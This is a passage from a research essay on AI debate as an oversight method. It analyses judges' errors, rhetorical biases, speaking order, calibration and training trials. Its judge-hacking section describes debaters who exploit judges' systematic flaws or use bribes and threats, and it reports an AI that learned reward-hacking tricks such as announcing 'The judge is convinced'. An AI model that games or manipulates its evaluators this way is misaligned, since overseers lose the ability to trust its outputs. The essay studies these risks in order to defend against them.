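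Some cases fall in between. A person who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist will struggle to judge a debate about the law on sonic booms, even if the experimenter doesn't know what the law says. Excluding that person is a test of basic knowledge, which is reasonable as long as the experimenter tests only facts that are settled and separate from the question under debate.

Few facts at the edge of a field are fully settled. For example, Carro and colleagues labeled as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A reader who takes "organs" to mean organs ready for transplant might well choose the opposite statement and be marked wrong. The team wrote the statements from published sources but did not have domain experts verify them. If labels are debatable in an experiment designed to have an answer key, they will be more debatable on questions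 that have no answer key.

Wrongly excluding judges is also worse than an ordinary error, because it removes the people most likely to expose the mistake. Widespread false beliefs are the most dangerous, and an experimenter is likely to share them.

Experimenters can record judges' beliefs without excluding anyone. Both teams reported each group separately, which at least shows whether a verdict depends on who is judging. Agreement between judges who began on opposite sides could also serve as a check on the verdict. With final accuracies of 70% and 44% and independent errors, two judges with opposing general beliefs would be right about 65% of the time when they agreed. That is better than a single verdict from a mixed panel, but not by enough to rely on for anything important.

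Experimenters could also select judges by their starting confidence, which requires no answer key. This works better for choosing judges for each question than for a whole experiment, because the same judge may be certain about vaccines and unsure about masks. An experimenter could therefore ask every judge for an initial answer to each question and assign each debate to judges who are unsure about it.

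On Rahman and colleagues' claims, this would have made almost no difference to final accuracy, which was 69% for judges who started at 70 or below and 71% for the confident ones. The confident judges did as well only because more of them were right to begin with. If both groups had started equally accurate and changed their minds at the same rates as in the experiment, the less confident judges would have ended up more accurate unless more than about 81% of opening answers were right. Judges are unlikely to start out that accurate on questions that need debate, so unsure judges look like the better choice for those questions. No experiment has yet assigned debates to judges in this way.

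## The mistakes judges make and the rhetoric that sways them

Judges who start out unsure still make mistakes. NYU judges chose the wrong answer in about one human debate in six. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates and consultancies where judges chose wrongly and labelled what had gone wrong in each.

### Why NYU judges chose wrong answers

The published percentages are consistent with totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so the table also gives counts. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one session could have several labels (the 24 debates have 58 in total).

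| Where the problem lay | What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge | Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater encouraged | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge | Stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge | Misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge | Read too much into the honest debater's style | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
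| Judge | Stopped right after changing sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge | Gave in to rhetoric | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge | Could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |
| Honest debater | Left out important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Honest debater | Did not answer the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Honest debater | Said something false, and it came out | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
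| Honest debater | Took part in a confusing exchange | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question | Had a false premise or a wrong official answer | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question | Turned on a slight difference in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Question | Had an answer that the story only implies | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |

In the "Cool War" debate, the judge overlooked the honest debater's evidence about arms. The judge had written down the mistaken reason where the debater could see it, and the debater had another round to correct it. Someone reading a static transcript could not have been corrected this way.

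That debate ended with the right answer, so it isn't among the nine in the table. Judges probably overlook arguments more often than the table shows, and sometimes still reach the right answer. Michael and colleagues labelled only the sessions that judges got wrong, so we can't compare how often inattention occurs in correct and incorrect verdicts.

The same story shows how a debater can encourage a false intuition. In both the human debate and the human consultancy, the person defending the wrong answer brought up the Cuban missile crisis. That history makes it seem natural for a Russian agent to arm Cubans against the Americans, but it has no bearing on what the agent in this spy farce wanted.

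Judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates, so comparing percentages of mistakes can be misleading. Judges missed a clear argument about equally often in both protocols, in 6% of all debates and 5% of consultancies. The large difference is in hidden evidence. In 14% of all consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which is enough to account for debate's whole ten-point lead.

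Better judges could not have prevented every mistake. Judges can't weigh a passage that nobody quotes, and in 11 debates the honest debater left out important evidence. Honest debaters also sometimes damaged their own case, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. When such a lie is exposed, a judge who punishes lying, as NYU judges usually did, will tend to vote for the wrong answer. In three debates, the question was faulty.

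If judges had noticed every clear argument, and this had reversed all nine verdicts, accuracy in human debates would have been 90% instead of 84%. If honest debaters had used their evidence well, and this had reversed all 11 verdicts, accuracy would have been 92%. Both figures are upper limits, and the gains overlap because some debates probably have both labels. Using more skilled debaters would not necessarily produce the second gain, since the dishonest ones would improve too.

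The ranking of mistakes is also uncertain. With only 24 debates, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 57% for missed arguments and from about 28% to 65% for omitted evidence. The four researchers who did the analysis had also debated and judged. They knew the correct answers, and an argument may look much clearer to someone who already knows it is right.

### Too sure and not sure enough

NYU judges were overconfident when they reported at least 90% confidence, in both debate and consultancy and whether people or GPT-4 argued. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 in human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three settings.

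The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes overconfidence at the top of the scale. A judge who reports 99% but is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, compared with −0.53 for reporting 88%. The difference is slightly more than the penalty for five more rounds at NYU, where continuing loses a judge 0.05 per round.

The human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* were underconfident, while its AI judges were consistently overconfident.

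One possible explanation is that people's confidence varies less than the difficulty of the task. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of debates and underestimated their accuracy. NYU judges were right in 74% of human consultancies and overestimated theirs. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, where accuracy was close to chance, even the most confident judges were right less than half the time. But the debaters, incentives and confidence scales also differed between these studies, so this is only a guess. If it is right, an experimenter can't correct one panel's confidence with a formula from another. Pushing every estimate towards the extremes would improve the calibration of Khan and colleagues' judges but worsen that of the others.

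### Debates with rhetoric added

Only two of the wrongly decided NYU debates are labeled for rhetoric. But the debaters chose their own styles, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of style. Liu and colleagues tried to isolate it by writing several versions of each of their detective-story debates. In every version, the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect each gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. Each of the 369 judges read one version and never saw the story.

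Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which one side used one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the debater picks one fact from the opening and keeps using it as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Jargon:** the debater dresses up ordinary facts in technical language, so that a small discrepancy in a witness's account becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
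- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on one of seven forms of bad reasoning, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.
- **Extra length:** the debater adds another reason, with supporting facts.

Half of the manipulated debates gave the rhetorical device to the side accusing the culprit, and half gave it to the other side. A judge swayed by the device could therefore reach the right or the wrong answer, so being swayed can be measured separately from being wrong.

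Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a rhetorical device and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Moving the device from one side to the other therefore changed the first speaker's win rate by about 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side that used the device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

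The results do not show which devices were responsible. The estimated effects were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for extra length. Only about 75 judges saw each device, and none of the four effects was statistically significant. The differences between the effects were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.956).

Judges did about as badly without the devices as with them, so the devices do not explain the poor overall accuracy. Judges were right in 37 of 72 plain debates (51%) and 153 of 297 manipulated ones (52%). If the manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the manipulated debates, these totals also imply that judges chose that side about 60% of the time when it was truthful and 57% when it was not. The devices therefore seem to help whoever uses them, with little sign that they help liars more.

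However, judges chose the first speaker in 70.8% of the plain debates, more often than when the first speaker used a device. If this difference is real, devices helped second speakers a great deal and first speakers not at all. The average of 8.6 points doesn't show this unevenness, which could reasonably be due to chance because the plain condition had only 72 judges.

The result is hard to carry over to real debates, partly because Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged when they added a rhetorical device. The opponent could answer the substance of the argument but could not point out the fallacy or mock the jargon. The effect might be smaller against a real opponent, who could do both.

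Extra length is also an odd example of a bias, because the added reason was relevant. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit. One judge read a version in which the side accusing the colonel argued at greater length, and voted against him because his large pockets seemed to give him a better opportunity. It is hard to say whether the length swayed this judge or the argument about pockets seemed stronger.

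Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so the result overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It may understate the effect a trained debater could have, because training would also select arguments, but over many more attempts and based on the actual judge's verdicts. About five people judged each manipulated debate, and Liu and colleagues treat their verdicts as independent. With only four stories, the published interval is probably too narrow.

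### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But they kept the same speaking order in every version of a story, so they are comparing two stories with two others. The same gap could appear if the innocent suspects in the second pair seemed guiltier.

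Some of the other data support an order effect. The six AI judges got 8 of 12 verdicts right on the plain debates of the second pair and 5 of 12 on those of the first, so the second pair's stories were not harder for every kind of judge. Among the people who explained their verdicts, about 70% chose the first speaker in three of the stories, and they split almost evenly in the fourth. Still, four stories are too few to establish the effect, and Carro and colleagues mention earlier evidence of the opposite bias, an advantage for the second speaker.

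Experimenters can balance out the effect of statement order without knowing whether judges favour the first statement or the second. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters wrote their statements for each round without seeing each other's, and the team then made a second version of every debate with the order of the statements swapped. If equal numbers of judges read each version, order favours neither answer on average, though it may still sway individual judges. Michael and colleagues had debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, partly for a similar reason and partly so that a dishonest debater would have to invent a story without first seeing the honest one.

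### Noticing the rhetoric

After giving their verdicts, Liu and colleagues' judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing something, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of judges in manipulated debates identified the side that used the device, and 11% identified the device.

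Judges who correctly identified the biased side chose it less often than the other judges did (48% compared with 63%, p = 0.014). This may mean that noticing rhetoric helps people resist it. However, judges answered the questions after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

These judges were also no more accurate, at 52% correct compared with 51% for everyone else. The debater using the device was honest in half of the debates, so a judge who marks down rhetoric will reject honest debaters about as often as dishonest ones. To be more accurate, judges have to ignore the style and weigh the evidence, which is harder than spotting the style.

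Even relying on physical evidence did not clearly protect judges. Those who mainly relied on it chose the manipulated side in 31 of 45 cases (69%). More confident judges may have been slightly more likely to choose that side, as the odds rose by 19% with each point on the seven-point confidence scale, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

### Judge hacking

Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use these devices. Training could produce similar behaviour without instruction, because it rewards whatever wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) described the danger as a debater finding a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might exploit a bug in the software that runs the debate. A debater might even offer bribes or make threats, and the judge would only need to believe that it could carry them out.

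Researchers now call this judge hacking. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) called for solutions to it in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that dishonest debaters could win if judges make systematic errors.

Systematic mistakes matter more than random ones because debaters can learn to cause them. Suppose two judges are each right in 84% of debates. The first makes mistakes at random, for instance when tired. Debaters can't cause these mistakes, so the honest debater keeps winning 84% of the time and training keeps rewarding honesty. The second judge is wrong only when the dishonest debater uses a certain kind of argument, which currently happens in 16% of debates. Once dishonest debaters learn to use that argument every time, this judge will always be wrong. The two judges would have identical scores in an experiment with untrained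 debaters.

A trick that helps both sides equally may do less harm, because when two copies of one model debate each other, both can learn it and the advantages could cancel out. The debaters would still waste words on it, and the judge would have more to see through. Liu and colleagues studied devices that seem to help both sides equally, but never let both sides use one in the same debate.

Some pressure to persuade can be useful. Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. But that team chose the best of sixteen drafts, which applies much weaker pressure than training, and did not reward debaters for finding flaws in the judges.

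The available training experiments used AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about human judges. Carro and colleagues describe one by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge, rather than a person, rates the answers. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. A model called Alice either answered alone, answered and then faced an opponent called Bob, or could also reply to Bob. When Alice answered alone, it learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing "The judge is convinced".

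One part of the experiment used a weakened judge that could not solve the problems unaided. When Alice replied to Bob's criticism, training with this judge led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn therefore made up for much of the judge's weakness. The weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on, about as fast as the normal judge's did without the reply.

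Few people would side with a debater merely because it announces that the judge is convinced. That is only slightly reassuring, because training a debater on human verdicts would reward it for exploiting weaknesses that people do have. None of these experiments trained debaters this way, so we don't know which weaknesses such a debater would learn to exploit, or how quickly.

### Better judges or better rules

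Missing a clear argument and misreading the question look like the easiest of the NYU judges' mistakes to fix with training, because the judge already has the necessary information and only needs to read more carefully. Requiring judges to state their reasons before deciding, as in the "Cool War" debate, can also help, because the debaters can then correct a misreading that the judge would not have noticed alone.

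Training also looks able to reduce overconfidence, since it is easy to show people how often they were right when they felt certain. Just showing judges the correct answer after each session does not seem to be enough, because NYU judges saw it every time and were still overconfident when they reported the highest confidence.

Changing the protocol makes more sense than instructing judges when the bias comes from order or length. An experimenter can show each debate in both orders and give both sides the same word limit, and neither step depends on judges resisting a bias they may not notice. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest requiring another round when judges stop too soon. Instruction seems less promising against rhetoric in general, because judges who already knew about a rhetorical device followed it as often as others did.

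Better judges and new rules for judges won't help much when the honest debater leaves out evidence or the question is faulty. Fixing those problems requires better debaters and better questions.

Judge hacking is harder to prevent, because debaters may find weaknesses that nobody thought to train judges against. When an AI judge stands in for people, Michael and colleagues propose collecting new human verdicts as the debaters improve, so that the AI judge does not keep rewarding tricks that people would now see through. This would not help with tricks that also fool people.

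Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted voting was the most accurate way to combine human judges' answers, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. But voting did not correct errors that most of a group shared, so a jury protects against hacking only if its members fall for different tricks. An experimenter could test this by letting debaters search for arguments that fool one half of a panel, then trying those arguments on the other half.

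## Training, practice and feedback for judges

Inattention and overconfidence seem like mistakes that judges could learn to avoid, and both teams that worked with QuALITY stories gave their judges feedback. NYU judges saw the correct answer after every session, while the annotators in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* saw it only in their practice week.

### What the judges were taught

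In the practice week, each of Khan and colleagues' recruits judged twelve debates on easy questions about magazine articles, six under a protocol that let them question the debaters and six under one that didn't. The real test used science-fiction stories, so recruits could learn how debates work but not much about the test material.

The team then withheld the answers to reduce learning effects. This makes sense in an experiment comparing protocols, because the protocols are harder to compare if judges improve partway through. It also means the main test can't show what effect continued feedback would have had.

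Michael and colleagues were trying to get close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, but they could collect only a few hundred sessions. They therefore gave judges as many chances as possible to correct their strategy along the way. After each session, the judge wrote down why the verdict had been right or wrong and rated the soundness of their own reasoning from 1 to 5. The debaters rated the judge's reasoning too.

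The NYU software also taught judges about the scoring rule by displaying a bar chart as they entered probabilities, showing the score they would get if either answer turned out to be correct. A judge deciding between 90% and 99% could see that moving to 99% would gain 0.14 points if right and lose 3.32 if wrong. The change is only worth making if the judge's chance of being right is above 96%.

The leaderboard may have discouraged honest reporting. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in judges who want a high average score, but a judge who mainly wants to finish first can have a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities.

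Liu and colleagues had about 15 minutes with each crowd worker. Each worker read instructions, passed a check that they understood the task, and judged one practice round with immediate feedback. The workers then did barely better than guessing in the main debate. One practice round evidently did not prepare them for the misleading evidence in the stories, though they might have done even worse without the practice.

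### Advice from the debates that went wrong

The NYU team also held group sessions to review debates that had gone wrong. They discussed a story only after every participant had debated or judged it, so nobody learned the plot early. By the time these sessions became regular, participants had plenty of experience with human debates, and they mostly discussed consultancy and GPT-4.

Michael and colleagues list the advice that came out of the sessions. For a judge facing a human consultant, it includes the following:

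- Push for a lot of evidence, since no rival will supply any.
- Tell the consultant your best story in favour of the other answer. Honest or not, the consultant will then search harder for evidence against it, and a dishonest one is more likely to be caught in a lie.
- Name the quotations you want extended, by their position in the text. Try passages that seem likely to matter, or pick some at random from parts that the consultant has not mentioned.
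- Ask for evidence *against* the other answer. A request for evidence in its favour is easy to dodge by claiming that the story contains none.
- Do not trust consultants just because they respond to your questions.
- Hide your frustration.

Judges questioning GPT-4 were advised to ask for bulleted lists, which contain more information, and for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending the wrong answer might reveal the right one. Judges also learned to suspect arguments with few quotations or irrelevant ones. Another suggestion was to threaten to vote against the model unless it gave only quotations. If these tactics produced little information, judges were to consider stopping and reporting low confidence.

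Most of this advice is sensible, but the judge in the "Cool War" consultancy tried several of these requests and still chose the wrong answer. A consultant who knows the techniques can prepare for them. At NYU, the same people served as both judges and consultants, and the sessions also advised dishonest consultants. If a judge asks for evidence on the other side, a consultant can say there is none or appear to comply, which is especially useful once the judge gets suspicious. The sessions may therefore have improved both judges and dishonest consultants, with no visible change in accuracy.

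Hardly any of the advice concerns debates between people, so the group sessions probably contributed little to the 84% accuracy in those debates. Practice and seeing the answers may have helped.

Consultancy may also have more room for improvement than debate. Khan and colleagues reviewed their judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of wrongly decided consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, so perfect questioning could have raised accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. In debates, judges were wrong 12% of the time and had overlooked something in a quarter of those cases, so better attention could have raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Good training might therefore shrink debate's lead over consultancy, and comparisons that use untrained judges may overstate it.

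### Looking for improvement over time

If practice works, judges should get better as an experiment goes on. In Khan and colleagues' five weeks of preliminary experiments, the same 21 people judged seven batches of questions in sequence and were not told the correct answers during that time. Their accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

That doesn't show that practice without answers is useless. The team changed something in nearly every batch: first the debaters' model, then a prompt that encouraged more conflict, later the length of the arguments and the way an AI model selected them. Each batch also used new questions, and the batches were small. The second had 152 judgments, about half of them in debates, so its accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points. These results could easily hide a gain of 3 or 4 points over the five weeks.

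In the last batch, the judges' experience did not make up for worse arguments. This batch came after the main test, when the judges had more experience than ever, yet their accuracy in debates between weaker models was lower than in every earlier result.

Judges at NYU saw the correct answers after judging, which makes a learning curve more likely. Michael and colleagues report accuracy by setting, not by date, but they have released their debates, so anyone could compare early verdicts with late ones. That comparison would have little statistical power, because with 154 human debates split into two halves, accuracy would have to differ by about 17 percentage points to give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

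It would also be hard to interpret, because the debaters were practising too and nobody held their skill constant. Accuracy could rise without any improvement in judging if honest debaters learned to quote better evidence, or fall even as every judge improved if dishonest debaters improved faster. Experimenters can avoid this problem with AI debaters by keeping the model unchanged.

Debaters' ratings of judges' reasoning might be more useful than the verdicts for detecting whether judges learned. If the ratings were higher in July than in March, that would be some evidence of learning even if accuracy had not changed. The debaters' standards could also have changed, so it would help to have outsiders rate a shuffled sample of the judges' written comments.

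A controlled comparison exists for AI judges, though it is only indirect evidence about people. Khan and colleagues showed an AI judge transcripts of NYU debates, each with its correct answer, before it decided a new debate. Up to four examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points, while further examples either made no difference or lowered accuracy. The weaker GPT-3.5 did not benefit. The team also tried using only debates that human judges had got wrong, expecting these to be more instructive. They worked no better than a random selection, and with more than four of them GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy began to fall. If people are similar, reviewing only failures may be a poor use of time, though a group of people can discuss why a debate went wrong and the AI judge could not.

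### How much a judge can learn from the answers

Judges learn little from seeing the correct answer after every debate if they are usually right. NYU judges averaged eight human debates each and made 24 mistakes in total across those debates, so a typical judge was wrong once or twice. The most common fault on the judge's side, missing a clear argument, occurred in nine debates, so at least half of the 19 judges never made that mistake and couldn't learn from it firsthand. Group review helps because each judge can study everyone's mistakes.

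Judges find it even harder to notice their own overconfidence. In NYU's human debates, judges' most confident verdicts were right 88% of the time. A judge with that accuracy has a 28% chance of getting ten such verdicts right in a row, and would then reasonably conclude that nothing needs fixing. The pattern only becomes visible across dozens of verdicts. An experimenter could pool the panel's verdicts and show every judge how often the panel was right at each level of confidence, which takes no extra judging.

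The possible gain is large. The table compares the NYU judges' average logarithmic score, with the small penalty for continuing removed, to the score a judge would have earned by reporting the panel's overall accuracy as their confidence in every verdict. In human debates, for example, that confidence would be 84% every time.

| Setting | NYU judges' average score | Score for a flat report |
|---|---|---|
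| Human debate | −0.81 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | −1.09 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | −1.06 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | −1.00 | −0.72 |

In every setting, the judges would have scored better by reporting the same confidence for every verdict, equal to their overall accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge with the same accuracy would score at least as well as that, so perfect calibration would be worth at least 0.18 points in human debates. Raising accuracy from 84% to 89% would improve the constant-confidence score by only 0.13 points.

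A few very confident mistakes can shift these averages a lot, and nobody could have known the panel's accuracy in advance. Still, judges who had the answers, the bar chart and a leaderboard showed the same shortfall in all four settings.

Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training for future judges. This can use general-knowledge questions instead of debates. Trainees give a probability with each answer, then immediately get a Brier score and see how often the answers they gave with 90% confidence were right. They can answer a hundred questions in an hour, compared with judging six or seven debates at Khan and colleagues' pace. It is uncertain whether the training carries over to debates, because no one is trying to mislead trainees on general-knowledge questions.

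Changing the response scale might achieve some of the same result without training. Khan and colleagues let judges report confidence only in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who reports 95% instead of 99% scores 0.06 points lower when correct and 2.32 points higher when wrong. The limit may also partly explain why that panel was underconfident, since judges who were certain could not report it.

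### Learning to judge or learning the dataset

Judges might become clearly more accurate without becoming more skilled at judging, because feedback reinforces the use of any clue that predicts the official answer. In a long experiment with one kind of question, some of those clues have nothing to do with the arguments.

NYU judges had an explicit reason to look for such clues, because their task was to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues explained to all participants how the questions were written. They consider this knowledge essential in their experiment because some questions contain mistakes, and a judge has to guess what the question's author had in mind. In the "Cool War" debate, the judge's closing comment mentions a feeling that the scapegoat plan is the story's final twist, along with the better reason that one debater's evidence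 had gone unanswered. Expecting a twist is useful when judging questions about old science fiction but would be a bad habit for questions about drug safety.

Judges could also learn the habits of particular debaters. The NYU feedback form asked participants to guess who else had been in the debate before they found out, and after a few months a judge might recognise how a colleague writes when defending a false answer. The advice about GPT-4 has the same weakness, because it works on a model that argues badly for falsehoods and might not help against a newer one. It may also have made judges less accurate when GPT-4 was honest. NYU judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant but only 74% when it was an honest one.

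Reliance on quotations is more ambiguous. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 annotators who responded said they decided mostly based on quotes. Checking claims against a source is good practice almost anywhere, but in these experiments the software marks genuine quotations automatically, so judges never have to ask whether a source is reliable or whether a study supports the claim.

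The NYU judges' opening probabilities nearly always stayed close to 50%, which is some evidence that they did not get much better at guessing answers from the questions alone. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time without a transcript, in a test taken after roughly two months of work. They might have gained a sense of how such questions work, or the questions might have been guessable from the start. Having newcomers answer the same 24 questions would have shown which.

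In any training programme, judges should routinely answer some questions without a debate, both before and after training. If their accuracy on these questions rises by as much as their accuracy with a debate, they have probably learned the dataset. Judges should also be tested on debates about a different subject, with debaters they have not met before.

### Feedback without an answer key

The NYU method of giving judges feedback depends on someone knowing the answer. Debate is meant for questions where nobody does, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judges may not get this feedback once an AI system is in use. There also won't be a question author, and when a user asks something ambiguous, the right answer depends on that user's situation and purposes.

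A supervisor could mix in questions with known answers so that judges keep getting feedback. That feedback would cover only questions people can already settle, and skill at judging those may not extend to the rest. Some answers become known only later, when a predicted side effect appears or a design fails, and by then the debaters may have changed.

A supervisor could also tell judges whether they agreed with the rest of the panel but, like screening by agreement, this might make the panel more uniform over time without making it more accurate.

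Feedback on how a judge reached a verdict is more reliable. Anyone with the transcript of the "Cool War" debate can spot the judge's mistake about the evidence without knowing why Pashkov sold the guns. A reader can also tell from a transcript when a judge has misread the question or ignored an unanswered objection. A reviewer, ideally one who doesn't know the right answer, could read a sample of judges' explanations and send them comments. This would catch careless mistakes, but not cases where a judge follows the transcript faithfully and is misled by it.

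### Forecasters and trial judges

Irving and Askell draw an analogy to forecasting, where brief training had lasting benefits and the best forecasters owed their results to particular methods and ways of thinking. Irving and Askell give no effect size, so the analogy supports trying a short course for judges but doesn't indicate how much it might help.

Forecasters also have two advantages over debate judges. They eventually find out whether they were right, and the events they predict aren't chosen to exploit their weaknesses, whereas a trained debater would choose arguments that exploit a judge's. Lessons in probability seem most likely to help judges with the part of their task that resembles forecasting, which is putting a number on their confidence.

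Liu and colleagues instead cite *Blinking on the Bench*, a 2007 article by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, which shows that trial judges are prone to quick, intuitive thinking when they decide cases. The remedies include checklists and a structured review of several factors. Liu and colleagues report that such measures have reduced the variation between different judges' decisions, but they again give no figure.

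Less variation between judges is desirable in a court, where similar cases should have similar outcomes, but in debate it has drawbacks as well as benefits. If three judges are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict will be right 93% of the time. If a checklist leads all three to make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 84% of the time. A checklist is therefore worth using if it makes individual judges more accurate, but evidence of greater consistency does not show that it does this.

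In the version that Liu and colleagues propose for AI debates, judges would assess the evidence, the logic and the responses to counterarguments before giving a verdict. This is inexpensive, needs no answer key and is meant to keep judges from overlooking a clear argument. Its effect on how much rhetoric sways judges is harder to predict, because a judge could give a jargon-filled argument high marks for evidence. Liu and colleagues recommend testing both this method and directing judges' attention to physical evidence.

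### A randomised trial of training

None of the experiments discussed above assigned judges to training at random. Khan and colleagues' panel had practice, then screening, then steadily improving debaters, so it is unclear which of these produced its 88% accuracy. Liu and colleagues' participants all had the same practice round. A randomized trial could separate these influences at moderate cost.

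If untrained judges are right 84% of the time and training raises this to 89%, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 730 judgments in each group to detect the difference with 80% power, assuming each judgment comes from a different person. Repeated judgments by one person carry less information because some judges are consistently better than others. The required sample therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from lasting differences between judges. The spread in skill estimated for NYU's human debates implies a ρ of about 0.025.

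| Judgments per person | Judgments needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 732 | 732 |
| 5 | 805 | 161 |
| 20 | 1,080 | 54 |
| 50 | 1,629 | 33 |

Around 20 verdicts per judge seems reasonable, because training someone for a single verdict is wasteful and 50 would require many questions and a lot of patience. If judges differed twice as much in log-odds, as crowd workers might, ρ would be about 0.1 and each group would need twice as many people.

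Both groups should read the same static debates, written in advance by the same AI models, so that the questions and the debaters' skill don't differ between groups. Both would practise on the same 24 debates, but only one would see the answers, which isolates the effect of feedback. A third group that went straight from the instructions to the test would show the effect of practice alone, and a fourth could use the checklist.

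The experimenter must assign people to conditions before any screening and include everyone assigned in the analysis. Otherwise, if the weaker trainees fail a test or drop out, the training will appear to have improved those who remain.

At nine minutes a judgment and $35 an hour, two groups of 54 judges would cost about $25,000, more than half of it for the practice debates. That is less than Khan and colleagues spent on annotators. Also testing each judge on 20 debates before training, and adjusting for these initial scores, would reduce the required sample by only about a tenth, because a score on 20 debates is a noisy measure of skill.

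Expecting a gain of five points may be optimistic, because perfect attention would have raised accuracy by at most about six points in NYU's human debates and three in Khan and colleagues'. Detecting a rise from 88% to 91% takes about 1,640 independent judgments per group, or roughly 120 people judging 20 debates each. A smaller trial that found no effect could not rule out a gain of that size. Calibration might improve more than accuracy, so the trial should record judges' probabilities and specify in advance a scoring rule for them as a second outcome.

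Half of the test debates should come from a subject that the practice did not cover. If judges trained on stories do better on new stories but not on medical claims, for example, the training has mostly taught them about stories. Detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many judgments as detecting one overall gain of the same size. A first trial could reasonably measure only the gain on the unfamiliar subject, since that is closer to what a supervisor would need.

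## Time limits, debate length and questions from the judge

A well-trained judge can still fail if the judge has too little time to read, or if the debate ends before anyone has answered a false claim. Experimenters can limit how long judges see the source text, which helps preserve the expertise gap, since a judge who has read the whole story hardly needs a debate. They can also limit how long judges have with the arguments, which affects how much of the debate judges take in, and the number of rounds, which determines whether debaters have to answer criticism.

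### Ninety seconds with the story

Before the NYU experiment with competitive debaters, some of the same researchers ran two studies in which debate did not help. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for a correct or an incorrect answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers did not see or answer each other's arguments.

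The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. Unlike Michael and colleagues' judges, they could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. They then had 30 seconds to choose an answer. At different times, each worker saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. The table gives their accuracy, split by who had found the wrong answer tempting when QuALITY's creators tested the questions.

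| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had skimmed the story | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who had read all of it | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The published dataset covers 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each one under every condition, so a benefit from the arguments of more than a few points would probably have been visible.

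In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference.

### A second round

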